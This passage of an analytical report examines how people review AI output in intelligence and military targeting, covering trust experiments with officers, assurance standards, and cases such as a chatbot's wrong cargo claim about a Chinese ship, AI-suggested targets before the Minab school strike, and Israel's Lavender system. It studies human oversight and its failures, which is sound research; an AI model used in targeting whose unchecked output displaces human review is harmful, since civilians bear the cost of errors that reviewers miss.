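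The UK Government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* (2025) allows assessment bodies to expand the standards to suit their needs. Some may have added rules on AI, and PHIA may have issued unpublished guidance within government. The lack of a public document is therefore only weak evidence that no such rules or guidance exist.

Accreditation has advanced furthest in defence. The Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, which appeared seven months after the study, requires someone to approve each use according to its risk. It is not clear that the study influenced the directive, which does not govern GCHQ or the Joint Intelligence Organisation. A wider system still looked some way off in January 2026, when *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) found that various factors were limiting both the supply of AI assurance services and the demand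 for them.

There is little public evidence on layered reports, briefings or the training review. The June 2026 essay *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* still describes a pressing need to teach analysts the basics of AI. It argues that analysts should learn to use AI output confidently, but that they do not need the statistical training required to build the tools.

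### What analysts ask for

An earlier CETaS report, *Human-Machine Teaming in Intelligence Analysis* (December 2022), concluded that machine learning could help analysts most by sifting and prioritising large volumes of data. According to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute highlights potential of machine learning in national security intelligence*, the report also found that technical explanations tended to concentrate on mathematics. It recommended different explanations for data scientists, analysts and oversight bodies, with a standard vocabulary for all of them. It also recommended that agencies involve analysts in testing prototypes and offer them data science as a support service. The freighter's analyst could have used such a service to ask what a score of 0.71 meant.

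Practitioners who spoke to Dstl for its 2023 guide had more basic questions. They asked "How do I know whether this AI is any good?" and whether they really needed it.

Interviewees in the 2024 study wanted to see a record of a model's past uses, to try models themselves, and to have language models cite sources accurately enough for an analyst to check them. One wanted agencies to put "meaningful bumps in the road" so that people would stop and question the output. This request fits the account in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (Pfaff, 2026), which treats weighing rival interpretations and bringing out dissent as central to analysis.

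*A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work* (Dorton and Harper, 2022) examines real cases in which someone in intelligence work gained or lost trust in an AI system. It uses the critical incident technique, in which people describe particular occasions in detail. The most prominent factors were how well the system performed and whether people could understand its results. Memories of real incidents are better evidence than opinions about imaginary ones, but they cannot show that the trust was deserved. An analyst may remember trusting a system because of its explanation, even if that explanation was merely fluent.

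### How Lushenko measured officers' trust

Balis and O'Neill interviewed experts and users across defence, academia and industry for their 2022 paper. They concluded that future commanders must understand AI well enough to challenge it as well as work with it. They also thought the hardest part of building trust would be changing the organisation that uses the software.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, used a conjoint experiment to test what affects officers' trust. In this kind of experiment, for example, people might rate flats whose rent, size and location vary at random. The researcher can then work out from the ratings how much location matters to them, without asking them directly.

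In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, who regulated it, how much control people kept and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust for each description from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust). Nearly 100 officers gave usable responses, with more than 800 ratings in total, according to Lushenko's own summary, Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*.

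Because the features varied at random, the difference between average ratings with and without a feature measures that feature's effect. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.25 equals one point on the original scale. The last column gives the main results in points on the original scale.

| Change in the description | Effect on trust (0 to 1) | In points on the five-point scale |
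|---|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.4 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.4 |
| Collecting intelligence instead of striking targets | +0.07 | +0.3 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.4 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 | −1.2 |

Civilian deaths affected the officers' ratings far more than anything else. But the officers were told the death toll before giving their ratings, and a commander cannot know it before making a decision. Their ratings may therefore reflect approval of the outcome as much as trust in the technology.

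Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manually operated AI. Their average trust was almost the same under American regulation (0.66) as under international regulation (0.67), so having some regulator may matter more than which one it is, although Lushenko emphasises the effect of international regulation. Trust did not clearly depend on which other countries had adopted the technology.

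Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, which seems a little strong. Even for fully autonomous systems, average trust was 0.59, above the scale's midpoint of 0.5. Average trust fell to 0.47 when civilian deaths were highest.

The experiment is also less relevant to intelligence analysis than its title suggests. Lushenko applies the results to strategic decisions, but the officers rated a technology used in war, not a report written with AI's help. Lushenko chose these officers because he could reach them, and they do not represent the American armed forces. However, he notes that a 2025 study by Miron and colleagues found that senior British officers weighed largely similar factors.

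In November 2023, Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. Modern War Institute reports that the cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission.

### A technical measure or a plain statement

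The table shows what each group seems to want and what that might mean for the freighter report. The entry for data scientists is the least certain, because none of these studies reports in detail what they want.

| Group | What they ask for | What it might mean for the freighter report |
|---|---|---|
| Officials without technical knowledge | A clear judgement, corroboration and an expert to question | "No independent source confirms the cargo" |
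| Officials with technical knowledge | The model's history, training and evaluation | The detector's test report, in an annex |
| Analysts | Error rates, a track record and accurate citations | The three-in-ten error rate and a list of all forty documents |
| Data scientists | Mathematical measures | Precision and recall at the chosen cut-off |
| Military officers | High precision, shared control and outside regulation | Who can still stop the boarding, and under whose rules |

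Turning a technical measure into a plain statement takes knowledge that neither the official nor the data scientist may have. An official who hears that the freighter's detector had 70 per cent precision in tests will naturally take that as the chance that these crates hold canisters. Precision on this route was only 37 per cent, because canisters are rarer there than in the tests. A more useful statement is "slightly more than one in three such labels is right on this route", but somebody must first supply the base rate of canisters on the route.

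One of Lushenko's officers mixed up accuracy and precision, asking for "precision above 95 percent accuracy" in strike systems that no human supervises. The example launcher detector discussed earlier would be 99 per cent accurate, because most objects are not launchers and it correctly ignores nearly all of those. Its precision, the share of objects it flags that are actually launchers, would be under 9 per cent. A supplier could truthfully quote the accuracy figure to an officer who needed to know the precision.

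### What people say and what they do

None of these studies shows that giving people the information they ask for leads to better decisions, and the experiments on displays suggest that some of it would not help. For example, an official may ask for a model's training history but not know how to use it.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that officials in the tabletop exercise may have acted differently because they knew researchers were watching. Demanding more evidence is an easy way to look responsible when delay has no consequences. The study also reports no comparison group that read the same assessments without any mention of AI, so the finding that scrutiny was unusual relies on a general sense of what is normal. The sample was small, with only 16 participants. The most persuasive result is that technically confident officials took over the discussion, because the researchers saw this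 happen.

Attitudes also change quickly. In September 2024, SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis*, a report by an American think tank with an Australian partner, described both countries' intelligence agencies as cautious about using generative AI because of the technology's limitations and unclear law and policy. Less than two years later, the CIA disclosed that it had produced an intelligence report entirely by machine. The British officials of January 2024 might now ask for much less assurance, as Hughes and colleagues predicted, without evidence that the systems had become more reliable.

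Trust ratings also may not predict who will accept a wrong answer. The experiments on wrong output had conflicting results. The cadets in Lushenko's survey said they would tolerate less accurate AI, while the West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than young civilians did. However, these were different groups of cadets doing different things.

CETaS could learn more by repeating its exercise with two groups of officials. Both would read the same report, with one planted error and an optional technical annex, but the researchers would tell only one group that AI had helped to write it. They could then count how many officials in each group opened the annex and how many found the error.

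## What happened when AI output was reviewed in war

War has provided tests of human review, though without the controls that an exercise with a planted error would have. Journalists have described a few cases in which people acted, or nearly acted, on wrong AI output, but most of the official records are secret.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen reported on CNN on 18 September that this was false and that an AI chatbot had made the mistake.

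Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its cargo list. The chatbot reportedly mixed public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst went back to AI to write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, and the write-up circulated within the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft took off. Officials then looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the operation.

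Two of CNN's four anonymous sources described the plan to board and the other two described the aircraft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Each of the most dramatic details therefore comes from two people.

The table compares each step with a check that could have caught the error.

| Step | Possible check | What is known |
|---|---|---|
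| A command lets analysts use the chatbot | System approval for this kind of task | Nobody has reported whether anyone approved it; CNN found no single military standard for verifying AI-generated information |
| The chatbot identifies the cargo | The analyst compares the answer with the manifest | The analyst either skipped this or missed the error |
| AI drafts the report | A second person reviews it before it goes out | If anyone did, they missed the error |
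| The report circulates | Recipients ask what the cargo claim rests on | If anyone asked, it did not stop the preparations |
| Forces prepare to board | Officials go back to the underlying intelligence | This worked, with aircraft already in the air |

"Human in the loop" covers three decisions. The output review clearly failed, the decision to act came close to failing, and too little is known to judge the approval of the system. The readers had a claim about the cargo but apparently did not know that a chatbot had inferred it.

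The analyst's second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. A report in the usual format looks as if colleagues have already checked it, so readers may see less need to check it than they would a chatbot's answer on a screen. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. American intelligence agencies must tell recipients when AI has substantially influenced what they receive, but nobody has reported whether this report carried such a notice. It is also unclear whether the duty applied, because the report came from a military command rather than an intelligence agency.

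The people preparing to board may have been in a different command from the analyst, which may have made matters worse. Three senators who wrote about the case said the report came from Special Operations Command Pacific, while Central Command is responsible for American forces in the Middle East. The people preparing to board may therefore never have dealt with the analyst, and so could not judge how careful the analyst usually was.

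Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, thinks the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. It may be, but the analyst could also have been short of time or assumed that someone else would check the cargo later. Training might help an analyst who trusts chatbots too much, but it would not help one who has too little time to check their output. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

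The outcome is only partly reassuring because, although a person stopped the operation, nobody has explained what prompted the closer look. The last check is fairly dependable if commanders always re-examine the intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, but the next false report could get through if one officer just happened to have doubts that day. Accounts also differ on who discovered the problem. Schuler credits officials, The Jerusalem Post credits a special operations analyst, and Keating writes that CNN's report leaves this unclear.

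Checking earlier would have been much safer. If wrongly boarding a Chinese ship would do 50 times as much harm as rightly boarding one would do good (an illustrative figure), the navy should board only when it is more than 98 per cent sure of the cargo. No unverified answer from a chatbot can justify that much confidence, so somebody should have gone back to the manifest before the report circulated. Launching the aircraft was still defensible if the ship was about to get away. Preparing the operation while others checked the intelligence would have kept the option of boarding open, provided that the check had to be complete before anyone boarded.

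One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". Outsiders cannot check whether the report was false, because CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The claim that it almost started a war is an opinion about how China would have responded. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN also did not specify where the ship was going.

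The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command did not immediately respond to the news agency AFP. Within days, Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also asked whether there had been other significant failures in AI-enabled targeting that the government had not disclosed. No official reply appears to have become public by early December.

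The senators wrote that strong standards should ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No agency could meet that goal, and human analysts have never met an equivalent one. An inspector general would learn more by asking how many errors reach disseminated products, how serious they are and at which step people catch the rest.

The senators also criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, the basis for the White House framework of October 2024. The revocation weakens the case that the framework is still binding, although ICD 505 refers to the framework separately.

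### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to a Bloomberg investigation relayed in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). Other counts go as high as 175. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) calls the strike the deadliest reported of the war.

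The best-supported explanation is outdated data. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises investigators' findings, as reported by the Los Angeles Times. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached commanders. People reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating the database. According to the New York Times, the imagery was seven years old.

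This was a known weakness. The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In the mid-2010s, some of the target data for Syria was 10 or 20 years old. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

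It is less certain whether commanders had any warning. PressTV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN report that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was outdated. PressTV is an Iranian state outlet with an obvious interest in making the strike look reckless, though it attributes the claim to CNN. The claim is compatible with the story of the missed note, because a general warning that a record is old is different from a note that a particular building has changed. If a large share of the records in a 1980s database carried the general warning, commanders could not have acted on it without giving up much of their target list, and they may have got used to dismissing it.

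### What AI contributed at Minab

Maven had a large role in the opening strikes. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude model, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Nobody has published evidence showing whether the school was one of them, or what Maven did with the record if it was. Maven may have recommended the building, moved it up a list or only displayed an entry that planners had already chosen.

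In any of these cases, the false description was already in the database, so a planner working from it by hand would also have seen a naval facility. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade followed much the same pattern without any AI.

AI could still have contributed by replacing a check that would have caught the mistake. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review told Bloomberg that overreliance on AI was a contributing factor, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and staff cuts. Erfan adds that the military relied on the system for work that used to take human analysts hours. If analysts used to look at a recent image during those hours, AI did make the strike more likely. But it is not publicly known what they did in that time, or whether they would have done it for this building.

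Officials describing a review that the Pentagon had not released listed AI among other causes, so Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes too far. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an independent investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. The investigation was complete by 10 July, according to an opinion article, *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done* (Mabourakh, 2026). Three days later, members of Congress demanded the findings, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The findings that have emerged since then come from officials speaking to journalists, so outsiders cannot see how much weight the investigators gave to each cause.

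### Who approved the Minab target

People approved the strikes. Under American doctrine, commanders decide whether to strike a target and must distinguish military objects from civilian ones. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war. When Bloomberg asked about flaws in the target database, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which oversees it, did not address them directly but said that its assigned analysts carry out thorough analysis.

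Another process, target vetting, is optional and checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target.

Several approvals add little assurance if every reviewer relies on the same record. Each reviewer could honestly confirm that the database described a naval facility. Vetting would have revealed the school only if someone had looked beyond that record, at a recent image or the 2019 note.

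Output review therefore failed at Minab because nobody compared the target record with current evidence. The missing information was the analyst's note and a recent image. System approval also failed, because somebody let a fast targeting system draw on a database whose weaknesses auditors had described six years earlier. If CNN's sources are right about the warnings, the decision to act failed too, because the commanders went ahead despite having a reason to pause.

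### Whether people or the pace were to blame

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who led Project Maven in its early years, puts the responsibility on people. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had become a moribund career while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. His own account makes it harder to blame the officers on duty, because their superiors had neglected the field for two decades.

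Others think the speed of the campaign overwhelmed the reviewers. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that former officials said the AI-supported systems had largely done what their designers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said militaries use these systems mainly to produce as many potential targets as possible and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

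The timing of the Minab error supports Shanahan's view. The military had almost seven years to act on the analyst's note, and people reviewed the building several times in that time. Planners also had more time to prepare the opening strikes than any later ones. About two dozen reviewers could have checked all the first day's targets in one working day, which is a small effort for a force about to start a war.

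The pace of strikes probably still mattered, because it determines how many old errors lead to strikes and how quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that one target record in 500 describes a civilian building as a military one (nobody has published a real figure). Striking 1,000 targets in a day would then produce about two such mistakes before anyone could learn from the first. At 50 targets a day, the first mistake would come after about ten days, and commanders could stop to check the remaining records before the second. If nobody corrected the data, the war's first 13,000 targets would include about 26 such mistakes.

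Staff cuts made either kind of failure more likely. Crow, Warren and other members of Congress complained in a letter to the defence secretary that parts of the Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm had lost key staff and leaders, and that the Army had stopped funding the programme's data platform and its training on protecting civilians. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon had underfunded human review of lethal decisions. An agency that speeds up targeting while cutting the staff who check targets has chosen, at least implicitly, to accept more errors.

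### How Maven changed after the strike

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the military had modified its AI targeting. According to Keating's summary, Palantir, which makes Maven, introduced upgrades meant to make the system re-examine its underlying intelligence before it recommends a target.

How much upgrading Maven helps depends on which data it can reach. If it rereads the same database, it will find the same naval facility. It could detect that the imagery is seven years old, which would be useful if it then withheld the recommendation until someone supplied a newer picture. If it only displays another warning, commanders may bypass it. For Maven to find the 2019 note, the military would have to connect the analyst's tool to the target database, which is a separate job from upgrading Maven. No published test shows how many outdated targets the modified system catches.

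Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that an automated comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a person to review. A public map is an attractive check because it is independent of the military's own records, but an enemy could label a barracks as a school. The comparison should therefore prompt a closer look rather than remove a target automatically. Each flag would need a reviewer, which would require some of the staff that the Pentagon has been cutting.

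### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known claims about hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli system. In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine reported, based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Its sources described officers who spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. Keating recounts that, according to +972, these officers acted as a "rubber stamp" despite evidence that the system was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time.

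The Israeli military denied the central claims. It said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. In December 2024 an Israeli intelligence official told the Washington Post that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation from the military's data-processing systems.

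These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The military described its rules, while +972's sources described what they remembered doing. The rules could require independent examination and officers could still spend only 20 seconds on each name. The official's statement about sign-off is also consistent with the sources' accounts, because they too described a human approval and complained only of how little it involved. The accounts do conflict over whether the software identified people as militants, and outsiders cannot resolve that without seeing the system or a sample of its records.

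If +972's sources are right, the check they described, confirming that the target was a man, was badly designed as well as short. They considered a female target an obvious mistake because the armed groups did not use women as fighters. The check would catch that mistake but miss any man the system had wrongly marked, such as a police officer or someone with the same name as a militant. A reviewer could have done it perfectly on every target and still approved nearly all of the errors.

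The size of the list also explains the temptation to review each person quickly. Reviewing 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and nearly 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. With a 10 per cent error rate, about 3,700 of those people would not have been militants, although the military did not necessarily attack everyone on the list.

According to +972, the 10 per cent error rate came from staff who checked a sample of several hundred people by hand before the military approved wider use of the system. Somebody apparently judged one error in ten acceptable for decisions about whom to kill, and then did not require reviewers to look for those errors. On this account, both system approval and output review failed, and reviewers lacked the evidence that had led the system to mark each person. The military says analysts had that evidence and examined it. If so, +972's sources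 were either mistaken or describing breaches of the rules.

### Petrov and the USS Vincennes

Two cases from the 1980s involved automated warning and tracking systems rather than modern AI. An officer was right to doubt the system's output in one case, and a crew misread accurate data in the other.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false and did not pass it on as an attack. According to later accounts, he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than the five missiles on his screen. Ground radar also showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from clouds had probably triggered the alarm. Keating thinks Petrov is the kind of person people imagine when they ask for a human in the loop.

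System approval failed here because the Soviet military had put into service a system that could mistake sunlight for a nuclear attack. Petrov did not know how often it did so. Output review worked because he had a clear idea of what a true alarm would look like and a separate source of evidence to check this one against. The readers of the Chinese ship report apparently had neither.

Petrov's success is weak evidence that people are good at judging such warnings. He later said that he had not been certain, and the case is famous because he turned out to be right. An officer who wrongly dismissed a real warning would have used much the same reasoning. Surprise attacks are rare, so an officer who doubts an alarm will usually be right, whether or not he is good at judging warnings.

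When the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 on 3 July 1988, the crew believed the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the crew's reports with the ship's recorded data. The data showed that the airliner had climbed steadily after take-off, stayed within a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian identification code.

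The crew had reasons to expect an attack. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had been warned about F-14s at the airport where the airliner took off. An operator reported a military identification code, which Fogarty thought had probably come from another aircraft on the ground at the airport. After that, some of the crew reported that the airliner was descending when it was not. Fogarty concluded that stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. The ship fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

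Output review failed on the Vincennes, which led to the decision to fire. The tracking system had produced the correct altitude, but the captain relied on his crew's reports of it. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he could not easily see that the aircraft was climbing. Fogarty recommended changing the display but not disciplining the captain.

The Vincennes case is harder to design review for than Petrov's. A rule that lets people override a machine protects against the kind of error Petrov faced, but it does not help when a crew has already decided what it is looking at and reads the data accordingly. The captain needed to see the altitude for himself, or to have someone whose only job was to compare the crew's reports with the recorded track.

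### What nobody has counted

Most of what the public knows about the Chinese ship, Minab and Lavender comes from anonymous sources, and much of it has passed through several news outlets. Officials who discuss classified operations risk prosecution, so their anonymity is understandable, but it also hides their motives. A targeting officer may prefer to blame the software, a supplier may prefer to blame the data, and an opponent of staff cuts may emphasise the cuts. Each could be telling the truth about one part of the case.

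Official records that might settle these questions are hard to obtain. The DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, lists a joint evaluation of how NGA had integrated Maven. The evaluation is dated 10 February 2026, 18 days before the strike on Minab. It is classified, so outsiders cannot tell whether it covered old target data.

An even larger gap is that nobody has published a count of the errors that reviewers caught. When an analyst deletes a false sentence from a draft, as the rules require, journalists don't hear about it. The Chinese ship case became news because officials caught the error so late. Correct results that reviewers wrongly rejected also go unreported.

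The known cases are therefore compatible with very different levels of performance. If reviewers in the Iran war rejected 2,000 false targets and missed three, review was very effective, even though one of the three was a school full of children. If they rejected 20 and missed 200, most of them in places no journalist has visited, review was close to worthless. Both sets of numbers are invented, but nothing on the public record rules out either.

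The claim in Keating's title, that human oversight won't solve the risks of AI warfare, is fair in the sense that review can fail badly. The cases do not show how often it fails, or whether the same operations would have gone better or worse without it. The inspectors general could begin to find out by asking commands how many AI results reviewers rejected and checking a random sample of the ones they accepted.
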